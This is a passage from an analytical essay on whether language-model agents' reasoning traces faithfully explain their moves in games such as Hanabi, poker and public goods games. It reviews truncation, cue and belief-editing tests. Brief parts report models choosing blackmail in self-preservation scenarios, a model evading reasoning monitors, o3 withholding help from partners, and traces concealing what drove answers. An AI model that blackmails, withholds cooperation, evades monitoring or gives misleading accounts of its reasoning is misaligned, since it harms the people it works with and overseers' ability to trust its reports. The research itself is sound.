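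The models also responded to the size of the payoffs. When the researchers raised the reward each player received from a partner's cooperation, the threshold in the calculation above fell from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%.

In the harmony game, each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so cooperation serves both self-interest and the common good. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 100% of the time, while the non-reasoning models it tested did not always cooperate. Each model was run only once per condition, and the comparison again mixes reasoning with other differences between models. But the result is what one would expect if reasoning mainly improved the models'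 understanding of the payoffs.

A direct test could use the numbers from the four-player public goods game. Contributing a unit lowers the contributor's score by 0.6 if players are scored individually, but raises it by 0.6 if every player receives the group's total. An experimenter could run one model in both versions, with and without a trace, using a model that contributes about half the time so that its rate could rise or fall. If this explanation is right, the trace should raise contributions when the score is shared and lower them when it is individual.

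Conflicting payoffs cannot fully explain the results, though, even in the games where reasoning did the most harm. In Li and Shirado's repeated game, groups of o1 gained less than a fifth of what groups of GPT-4o gained. Free-riding maximises a player's score in one round, but over ten rounds it can lower the player's total score if the others respond by giving less. The prompt didn't tell the agents how many rounds there would be, so o1 may have treated each choice as the last. An agent that reasoned carefully about its own long-term score might have contributed more. The reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* responded strongly to their partner's strategy as the game went on, so newer models may be less inclined to treat each round in isolation.

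Shared goals also don't guarantee that a model will reason cooperatively. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied groups of agents that had a cooperative objective and lost nothing by helping a partner. In private reasoning, o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times across its runs, and both o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote about trading although the environment had no market. The paper concludes that some models failed because they deliberately withheld help. The word counts are less direct evidence for this than an experiment would be. GPT-4.1-mini also did badly, but it rarely wrote about withholding and failed because it handled the task poorly. Still, o3 wrote as if it were bargaining when it had nothing to gain by it, and a model could bring the same competitive reasoning to a team game such as Hanabi.

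## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

The bargaining terms in o3's private reasoning may have led it to withhold help, or it might have withheld help without them. Only an intervention can distinguish these two possibilities. Most faithfulness tests come from work on exam-style questions, and they do not all measure the same thing.

### Four properties of a trace

In an invented Hanabi turn, the blue stack stands at 1, and a partner has just given a hint that only the agent's first card is blue. The agent writes, "My partner must have had a reason to mention this card. It is probably the blue 2, so I will play it." It then plays the card.

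This trace is consistent with the move. It is also plausible, since anyone who knows the game would find the reasoning sensible. Dependence and completeness are harder to see. Dependence means that different text would have led to a different move, and completeness means that the trace leaves out no important influence on the move.

A trace can be plausible and consistent even if the agent's action does not depend on it. For example, if the agent plays any card that a partner has just hinted, changing "blue 2" to "blue 5" in the trace would not change its move, even though nobody could play a blue 5 yet.

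A move can also depend on implausible reasoning. The agent might write that four copies of the blue 2 are still unseen, although the deck only held two, and play the card because of that count. Correcting the count would change the move.

A move can also depend on an incomplete trace. Suppose the agent favours whichever move the prompt lists first, which in this case is playing the first card. The order of the list might lead the agent to write an argument for playing that card, and the argument might then lead it to make the move. Editing the argument would change the move, but someone reading the argument would not learn that the order of the list had influenced it.

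Conversely, the agent might settle on the move before writing anything, for exactly the reasons it goes on to give. The trace would be complete, but editing it would not change the move. Lanham, Chen and colleagues warn in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning which does affect the answer can be unfaithful.

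### Truncating, corrupting and rewording the trace

Researchers still use the tests that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and answered questions from eight multiple-choice datasets. It wrote out its reasoning, usually in three to six sentences, before choosing an option.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably did not decide it. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

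In the corruption test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one example, 30% of a population owns at least one television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to work out what share of the population owns at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues explain that the model often picks the option closest to its wrong result, but 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was. A changed answer therefore shows that the edit had an effect, but not that the model followed the edited reasoning to its conclusion.

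In the paraphrasing test, by contrast, rewording a faithful trace should leave the results unchanged. A model could hide useful information in its choice of words, where a human reader would miss it. The researchers had another model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and then let the original model finish the trace. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording probably carried little hidden information. Replacing the whole trace with dots, as Wei and colleagues had done, did not improve accuracy over answering directly.

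How much the answers depended on the trace was largely unrelated to how much the trace improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did in any other question set except algebra. Similarly, if a team's average score in a game is the same with and without reasoning, its individual moves may still depend on the traces, because improvements in some positions can cancel out mistakes in others.

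Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without writing anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises later work with a consistent finding, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. So a dialogue agent is more likely to depend on its trace when it has to count unseen cards than when a partner has told it exactly what to play.

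Truncating or corrupting a trace mainly tests whether the model's answer depends on it, and a trace can fail these tests without being misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace when they already held a strong belief about the answer, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their belief was weak.

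### Planting a cue

The cue test checks whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put examples in the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them and didn't mention the examples.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a common version of the procedure. The experimenter records the model's answer to a plain question, then asks again with an added sentence that suggests an option the model did not pick, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The test counts only the cases where the model switches to B, and in those a judge reads the new trace and decides whether it mentions the professor.

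Reasoning models often fail this test as well. Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Zaman and Srivastava got similar results from three small models without reasoning training. At least 80% of the traces they checked omitted the cue, regardless of the questions or type of cue.

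Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless object to calling all these traces unfaithful. A short text can't report everything that happens inside a model, they argue, so the omission may only make the trace incomplete. To see whether these traces still affected the answers, they separated two routes by which a cue can act. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when its prompt is $x$ and its trace is $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the cue and the trace the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

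$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$

$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$.

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the cue is added to the prompt but the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the cue is left out of the prompt but the trace it produced is used. With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the cue had changed the answer by changing the reasoning. The traces didn't mention the professor, so they were incomplete even though the answers depended on them, as with the agent that favours the first move on its list.

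The researchers also sampled many traces per question to see whether any mentioned the cue. With 16 attempts and the professor cue, one model produced at least one trace that did so about 90% of the time. The other two stayed below half, and extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in formatting or in the prompt's code. This suggests that some omissions happen by chance. But a game log usually holds one trace per turn, so a reader sees only that trace, even if another attempt might have mentioned the cue.

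It is hard to tell whether a trace mentions a cue. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the cue did, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. They repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

Tests of faithfulness often seem to disagree. Many traces that failed the cue test passed other tests, in which Zaman and Srivastava replaced the trace with dots, or trained the model to forget one of its reasoning steps, and then checked whether the answer changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others. A faithfulness result therefore means little unless the researcher reports which test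 produced it.

### Unfaithful traces without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, and a model may treat them differently from the influences present in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, and its traces may show how it justified each answer.

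Gemini 2.5 Flash applied different standards to two versions of a question about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. One of those 126 traces contains the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents. That argument and the hemisphere comparison each sound reasonable alone.

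The researchers tested 15 leading models of the time on 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, so some pairs may reflect inconsistent recall more than an attempt to justify an answer already settled on.

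These low rates don't contradict the poor results on planted cues. The cue test includes only questions where the cue changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, including the many on which the model had no noticeable bias. Their test can also detect only one kind of hidden influence. They describe it as a measure of behavioural faithfulness, which is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to match the model's internal process.

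Hanabi would allow a similar test, because swapping two colour names, such as red and blue, throughout the prompt doesn't change the game. An agent that hints red in the original should hint blue in the swapped version. If it still hints red and gives a new argument for it, the colour's name has influenced the move but isn't among the stated reasons.

### Results from newer models and agents

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, applied truncation to a game-like task. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The probability of the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter.

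In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the trace. When the model clearly committed to a move in writing, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and when the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move tended to follow the transplanted text. A single trace can thus contain text that affects the choice of move, followed by text that only elaborates on it. The agent had no partner and could see the whole grid, so a Hanabi player could settle on a move at a quite different point.

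*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's stated motive affects its decision in scenarios where it can resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader might take them for its motive. Similarly, what a game agent writes about trust before it cooperates could have little effect on its decision to cooperate.

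Developers track a related property, monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi relays a later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### Editing one belief in a game

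Games suit this kind of experiment because a program can save an exact position and return to it as often as needed. In the invented Hanabi turn, the experimenter saves the full prompt, including the state, the history and any belief record, and cuts the trace after "It is probably the blue 2". The agent then finishes the trace and chooses a move, repeating both steps many times from the same point. These plain reruns show how much the move varies when nothing has changed.

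Next, the experimenter replaces "blue 2" with "blue 5" and has the agent finish the trace the same number of times. Both beliefs fit the hint. A partner might hint at a blue 2 because it is playable, or a blue 5 because the deck has only one and the agent must not discard it. Since the prompt doesn't contradict the new belief, the agent has no obvious reason to reject it.

Suppose the moves come out as follows.

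| Move | Probability with "blue 2" | Probability with "blue 5" | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the first card | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Give a hint | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Discard another card | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance summarises the change in one number. If $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities of move $a$ before and after the edit, it is

$\text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.5$.

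A distance of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the two sets of moves do not overlap. Here, half of the probability has shifted from playing the card to the other two moves. The direction also makes sense, since an agent that thinks it holds the blue 5 should not play it yet. The experimenter should predict the direction in advance, because an edit that merely confused the agent could produce an equally large distance.

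Even without an edit, the distance between two batches of runs is rarely zero. With the probabilities in the "blue 2" column, it would average about 0.2 for batches of ten runs and about 0.07 for batches of 100. A distance of 0.2 from ten runs is therefore no evidence of an effect, while 0.5 from 100 runs would be strong evidence.

Two further edits would make the result easier to interpret. Rewording the sentence as "The blue 2 is the likeliest card" should leave the moves roughly unchanged. If it shifts them as much as "blue 5" does, the agent is reacting to the interruption or the phrasing. The experimenter could also write only "It is a blue card" and keep the agent from naming a rank later in the trace. If the agent still plays the card 70% of the time, the belief that it was the blue 2 didn't make the move more likely, even though a contrary belief was enough to stop it.

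*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied similar interventions to poker agents' written beliefs about their opponents. In a cooperative game, the most informative beliefs to edit would be those about partners, such as what they know or why they gave a hint, because the agent needs those beliefs to coordinate.

### The next move and the rest of the game

The distance of 0.5 describes one move. To measure the effect on the team, the experimenter has to play each version to the end with the same deck order, letting the partners respond, and then compare average scores.

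The two effects can differ greatly. If the first card really is the blue 2, an agent that gives a hint this turn may play the card next turn, and the final score may be the same. But suppose the team has one life left and is on course for 18 points. An edit that raises the chance of a fatal mistake by 0.05 would lower the team's average score by 0.9 points under the published rules, although the total variation distance might be only 0.05.

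Partners can reduce or increase the effect of an edit. A partner who sees the agent keep a card after a clear hint may repeat the hint, wasting a token, or conclude that the agent knows something and change plans. The edited belief may also affect later turns through the belief record. To separate this effect from that of the move, the experimenter could restore the original record after the edited turn in one set of games and keep the edited record in another. If scores differ between the two sets, the edited belief affects the score through the record as well as through the move.

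Pushing agents to act on their beliefs doesn't necessarily help the team. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) tested this in a game where players try to work out who is secretly working against them. When the prompt told agents more forcefully to follow their top suspicion, agreement between beliefs and actions rose only from 0.250 to 0.280. The good side won 36.2% of 80 games with this prompt and 41.2% of 80 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When an agent suspects everyone about equally, following its top suspicion is little better than guessing.

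### Unnatural edits and repeated reasons

An edited trace may contain a sentence that the model would almost never write in that position. The model's reaction then shows how it handles odd text, which may be a poor guide to how it uses its own reasoning. Macar and colleagues found that edits the model did not generate itself had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling. In resampling, the experimenter has the model continue many times from the same point and selects the continuations that contain the desired belief. The text is natural, but the selected continuations may differ from the others in more than that belief. For example, an agent that writes "blue 5" may also be reasoning more cautiously, which would make it less likely to play the card regardless of that belief.

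A model may notice that its trace has been edited and change its behaviour, which is a possible problem with edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, 2026) found that recent reasoning models had only a slight ability to tell when their traces had been altered, and struggled to identify what had changed. Even a direct warning may have little effect. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports that when researchers planted a belief in models' internal states, it still appeared in 90–97% of outputs after a warning. These findings make it less likely that edits fail simply because the model notices them, but a sentence can still disrupt the reasoning without the model being able to identify it.

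The experimenter can change the game instead of editing text. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes tests that alter the factor given as decisive in the trace and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If an agent wrote that it was discarding a card because the team had run out of hint tokens, the experimenter would give the team two tokens and run the turn again. If the agent discards just as often, it probably either named the wrong reason or had another reason that was sufficient by itself.

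Repetition can cause a different error, making a relevant trace look irrelevant. Suppose the agent writes that its first card is probably the blue 2, and three sentences later that the card fits on the blue stack. If the experimenter edits only the first sentence and keeps the rest, the agent can rely on the second. If the agent rewrites the rest, it may reread the hint and again conclude that the card is the blue 2. Macar and colleagues raise the same problem with removing a step, since the model may repeat it. The experimenter can count how often the original belief returns and analyse those runs separately.

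Two reasons can also support the same move. An agent might play a card because it is probably the blue 2 and because the team has lives to spare near the end of the game. Editing either reason alone might not change the move, while editing both might. A null result from a single edit is therefore weak evidence that the trace had no effect. A clear shift in the expected direction is much stronger evidence that the trace influenced the move.

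### The case against treating traces as thoughts

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025, revised 2026), Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop reading traces as thoughts. They accept that writing a trace improves a reasoning model's answers, but deny that the trace therefore shows how the model reached them. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing requires the text before it to be valid or to mean what a reader takes it to mean.

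Their strongest evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a study of small models trained to solve mazes. The training data included the steps of a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check each step of a new trace by program. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other models on traces swapped in from different mazes, which were useless as reasoning about the current maze. These models did as well as models trained on the correct traces, or better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than the meaning of the steps. The study concludes that requiring traces to be meaningful is unnecessary for performance and may mislead readers.

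Similarly, among language models trained to answer ordinary questions, those that learned from incorrect reasoning paired with correct answers outperformed those that learned from correct reasoning. Traces can also mislead people. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when shown the reasoning. A human playing alongside an agent is often in the same position, because she can't see her own cards and may trust a bad hint if it comes with a fluent explanation.

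The swapped traces show that a model can benefit from text whose meaning is irrelevant to the problem, but not that meaning plays no part in models trained on ordinary language. The maze models were trained from the start on traces that didn't match the maze, whereas language models are trained on vast amounts of text in which conclusions follow from reasons. The transplanted reasoning in the grid world is more direct evidence about language models, and there the forced move tended to follow the new text. Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effects likewise show that an influence can reach the answer through the content of a trace, though neither result shows that every sentence in a trace is a truthful report.

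*Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a position between the two, which treats a trace as an "externalized computational state" and not as an explanation for a reader. A belief record fits this description well, because the agent needs the list of possible cards for its next turn whether or not anyone else can understand it. On this view, it is useful to ask how the agent uses the text, and editing a belief helps to answer that without assuming that the text is a thought.

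Kambhampati and colleagues make an exception for text that commits a model to something outside itself, such as a request to another program, because the recipient has to understand it. Unlike a private trace, an agent's hints, moves and messages to partners are commitments of this kind, so an observer can hold the agent to what it told its partner even when its reasoning proves nothing. Kambhampati and colleagues advise checking the solution itself instead of trusting the trace. In Hanabi, a program can check whether a move was legal and whether a card was playable, but verifying that a hint was the best one available is much harder.

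## Checking the trace against the chosen move

Interventions require control over the agent, but someone who has only a game log can still check whether the agent's stated conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether the agent then made the move it announced. An observer who compares only the reasoning with the move can't tell which of these two steps failed.

### Why poker suits the check

In most games, someone has to judge whether a conclusion follows from an argument in prose. In poker, two numbers capture much of the decision, so a program can do it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used Texas Hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and bet on having the best hand. A player's equity is the chance of winning the pot. The pot odds are the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after paying it:

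$\text{pot odds} = \dfrac{\text{call}}{\text{pot} + \text{call}}$.

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167. If we ignore later bets, a call makes money on average when the player wins more than one time in six. A program can estimate the player's chance of winning, or equity, by dealing the unseen cards many times, and use it to produce a reference move for every decision.

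Poker is also purely competitive, so no player needs the others to understand their moves, and players often gain by being misunderstood. This probably has little effect on whether an agent carries out the move it has announced, but it may well affect how willing the agent is to take risks.

### A mismatch created by the parser

Wang had four copies of one model play 200 hands at the same table, giving each copy a different prompt. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then a line beginning "DECISION:", then the move in a format the program could execute. Wang compared two parsers for finding the stated conclusion. One searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match, while the other read the "DECISION:" line.

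| Model | Mismatch, free-text parser | Replies it could parse | Mismatch, explicit tag | Replies with a readable tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few to measure | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The free-text parser fails because agents discuss moves they don't intend to make. Suppose an agent writes, "I should raise. Against a tighter player it would be best to call." The parser returns "call", and when the agent raises, the log wrongly records a contradiction. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its trace separately from its answer, so the parser had almost no prose to parse.

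Haiku's two rates may not come from the same decisions. Judging by their confidence intervals, the 26.4% is based on roughly 200 decisions and the 0.7% on roughly 1,900, so the prompt probably changed along with the parser. But Flash-Lite's rate fell almost as steeply, even though Wang did not use the longer prompt described below on that model, so the parser change is probably the main cause of the drop.

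The low rates are weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because the tag comes directly before the move and an agent can match the two by copying one word. A model that reasoned towards folding and then wrote "DECISION: raise" would pass as long as it raised. The tag removes the parser's errors, but it also shifts any real contradiction to the step between the reasoning and the tag, which this check doesn't cover.

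### A hand in which the rule says raise

Wang ran another 150 hands with Haiku in every seat to examine that link. The prompt required each agent to write four labelled lines before its move: its estimated equity, the pot odds, a rule and the decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

In one logged hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, well below its equity, but Haiku wrote "call" and called. It explained that calling was profitable and that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents". The move matched the decision stated in the trace, but that decision did not follow from the rule Haiku had written one line earlier.

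Wang describes this as an invalid inference from the agent's own premises. But the rule came from the prompt, which supplied the whole line and told the agent to show its work in that format. Haiku may have copied the rule as a formality and decided on the grounds in its last sentence, about marginal strength. If so, that sentence is faithful to how Haiku chose the move, and the rule is misleading.

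The rule is also crude. It ignores how much a raise costs and that opponents who stay in after a raise tend to hold good cards, so a competent player might well have called.

### What the errors consisted of

Of Haiku's 1,928 fully labelled decisions, 62.1% matched the reference move. Wang could classify 653 of the 731 that didn't. Wang also ran the same diagnostic on DeepSeek-Reasoner for 200 hands.

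| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to plausible numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku had no dominant weakness, while DeepSeek rarely misapplied the rule. Haiku misapplied it in 11.3% of its fully labelled decisions and DeepSeek in 3.1%. This difference is probably real, even though Wang had to exclude the 38% of DeepSeek's replies that left out the labelled answer. To match Haiku's overall rate, DeepSeek would have had to misapply the rule in about a quarter of the excluded replies, eight times as often as in the replies Wang could read.

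Wang argues that these results don't depend on the reference policy, because the test compares the agent's decision with the agent's own numbers. That is true of each individual misapplication, but the percentages in the table do depend on the reference policy, because it was used to determine which decisions counted as errors. Suppose an agent's true equity is 0.42, but it writes 0.10 and then raises at pot odds of 0.167. Its own estimate calls for a fold, but the raise matches the reference policy, so the hand is left out of the table.

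The equity category has a similar weakness. About four-fifths of DeepSeek's larger misses were underestimates. If the simulation dealt opponents random cards, an agent that sensibly lowered its estimate after a large bet would appear to have made a mistake.

### Caution and the stricter prompt

In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the agent erred towards caution by calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Its stated equity exceeded the threshold by 0.19 on average, about the same margin as in the logged hand. Wang reasons that an agent unable to compare the numbers would err in both directions, so something else must be making Haiku cautious.

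The inference also requires knowing how often the rule prescribed each move. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule prescribes a raise with any equity above 0.05. Almost every hand meets that threshold, and any move other than a raise counts as cautious, so even an agent that picked its moves at random would look timid. A real bias is still likely because 99.5% is so high, but its size is uncertain.

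Wang then tested whether a prompt could remove the caution. Two seats kept the labelled format, and two received an added instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, and to raise "even with a weak-looking hand" whenever the numbers supported a raise. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

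So Haiku could compare the numbers in many of the cases where it had seemed to fail. Wang attributes the improvement to less hedging. Another explanation is that the original prompt only asked Haiku to write the rule down, while the new one required Haiku to follow it. If so, Haiku's earlier misapplications came from using its own judgement where it thought it was allowed to.

Another of Wang's comparisons shows how scoring can mislead. One of the four original prompts stated a rule but asked for no written work. With this prompt, Haiku matched the reference in 54.6% of decisions, barely more than the 53.1% without a rule, and Flash-Lite did worse with the rule than without it. Wang concludes that supplying a rule doesn't reliably improve compliance with it. But the prompt allowed either a call or a raise whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise when equity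 exceeded them by more than the 0.05 margin. An agent that called above that margin would be marked wrong even though it had followed the prompt.

### Poor play and poor explanation

Wang's study revises the claim in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) that there is a "knowing-doing gap" between what models reason and what they play. In that paper's clearest case, the small model Qwen2.5-3B held a 3 and a 10, correctly reasoned that the hand was weak and that folding was best, and then raised. Its move contradicted its own conclusion, which almost never happened in Wang's tagged decisions. A model of that size may simply be less reliable than Haiku.

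GPT-4o failed differently in another of their cases. It held a king and a 10, called the hand weak and preferred to fold, although its equity was about 60%. The fold follows from that assessment and may have been caused by it. This trace would score poorly in an audit that compares the move with the true equity, even though the fault is a mistaken belief about poker.

Dai and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by scoring factual accuracy and consistency separately. They had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 traces per model on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, Qwen2.5-3B averaged only 0.18 for factual accuracy but 1.53 for agreement between its reasoning and its action. Its reasoning was usually wrong about the game, but its actions still mostly followed that reasoning. Across models and games, the agreement scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88. These averages can't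 be converted into mismatch rates, because a few complete contradictions can lower the average as much as many slight ones.

A trace that passes the checks on both links may still be a rationalisation, since an agent that had already decided to call could write down an equity that justified the call. To find out whether the equity affected the decision, Wang would have to change it from 0.42 to 0.10 in the trace and see whether the agent folded.

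### Editing opponent profiles in TriEx

TriEx, the poker study by Wang and colleagues (a different Wang), includes an experiment of this type, but it edits the agent's written beliefs instead of the trace. Six models played against one another and against five programs with fixed styles, such as one that called often and rarely raised. Before each move, an agent wrote a one- or two-sentence explanation and filled in fields for its hand strength, attitude to risk, main goal and the opponent profile that had influenced it most.

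The profiles work like the belief records described earlier. After every hand, the agent rated each opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and these ratings went into its later prompts. Against the fixed-style programs, the models soon agreed on who was aggressive, but not on who tolerated risk.

Wang and colleagues then changed one trait, left the rest of the prompt as it was, and asked for the move again. They shifted a rating p to a new value p′ by

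$\ln\dfrac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\dfrac{p}{1-p} \pm 2.5$,

which turns 0.5 into 0.92 or 0.08. That is a drastic edit, since a rating could move by at most 0.05 per hand in normal play. On average, 26% of decisions changed after an edit to aggressiveness and 27% after an edit to risk tolerance. Consistency with the expected direction was 89% and 88%.

The 26% is weak evidence that written beliefs affect play, because nearly all the changed decisions would probably have changed without the edit. For aggressiveness, the researchers also reran the original prompts unedited, 50 times for each model and direction. Averaged over the six models, the move differed from the logged one in 25.3% of decisions with the edit and 24.6% without it. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, about three percentage points.

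Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are similar and base their argument on the direction of the changes, because random variation should favour neither side. The averages give that argument little support. If the belief were guiding the moves, opposite edits should shift them in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about five percentage points less often whether opponents were made to look more aggressive or less. Qwen3-32B raised about four points more often after either edit. Opposite edits also moved the share of folds in the same direction for Grok-3-mini and Llama.

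The consistency scores may be high partly because many decisions stayed the same. If an unchanged decision counts as consistent, and 26% of moves change at random, half of them in the expected direction, the score would be 74% plus 13%, or 87%. Before the scores could support a causal claim, the same calculation would be needed for unedited reruns. The expected direction is also unclear, since a player facing an aggressive opponent might fold more often to avoid large losses or call more often to catch bluffs.

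Comparing the upward edit with the downward one would be a better test, because any effect of rerunning alone is present in both. By that measure, the written profiles in TriEx had at most a small effect on most models' average play, though they may have mattered more in particular hands.

### Rules and model judges

TriEx also audits the explanations from outside, using fixed rules and the six models, which take turns as judges. A judge sees the cards, the odds, the explanation, the profiles and the move, and scores the explanation's faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its instructions are mostly about consistency. For example, if an agent calls itself conservative and then raises by at least three-quarters of the pot, the score for risk attitude can't exceed 2. The judge also has to rate how well the explanation reflects the real decision process, but nothing in the log shows that process.

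The judges labelled 43% of 2,427 explanations as likely rationalisations. The rate was 31% before any shared cards appeared and 61% to 65% afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as positions become more complex. But complex positions are also harder to play and to judge, and the judges agreed less with the rules in these later stages, so the rise could come from less faithful explanations, the difficulty of play or the difficulty of judging.

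The judges' faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.39 with a strict rule-based check, where 1 would mean that both ranked the decisions identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. This check assessed whether the executed move made sense given the pot odds, the chips remaining and the size of the raise, so it measured the quality of the play rather than the faithfulness of the explanation. One would expect a low correlation if bad players often explain themselves honestly. Neither a low nor a high correlation with this check would show how well the judges detect unfaithful explanations. The correlation was 0.78 when the judges' scores were pooled and compared with a simpler check that also looked for contradictions and missing claims in the explanation.

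Even the simpler check sometimes seems to have assessed the move rather than the explanation. It classed the explanations for all 278 high-risk moves as rationalised, compared with 11% of the explanations for other moves. Some of those 278 explanations were probably bad, but the 100% rate suggests that a risky move was enough for an explanation to be classed as rationalised, whatever the agent had written.

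The judges did much better at saying whether an agent had ranked an opponent too high or too low on a trait, with accuracies between 95% and 99.9%. They had both the agent's ratings and the measured statistics, so they only had to compare two rankings. When they had to score the overall fit, the correlation with the measured discrepancy ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-32B to 0.72 for GPT-4.1-mini. Model judges seem dependable when the answer is in the log, but the log usually doesn't show whether a trace is faithful.

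### The search for a cooperative equivalent

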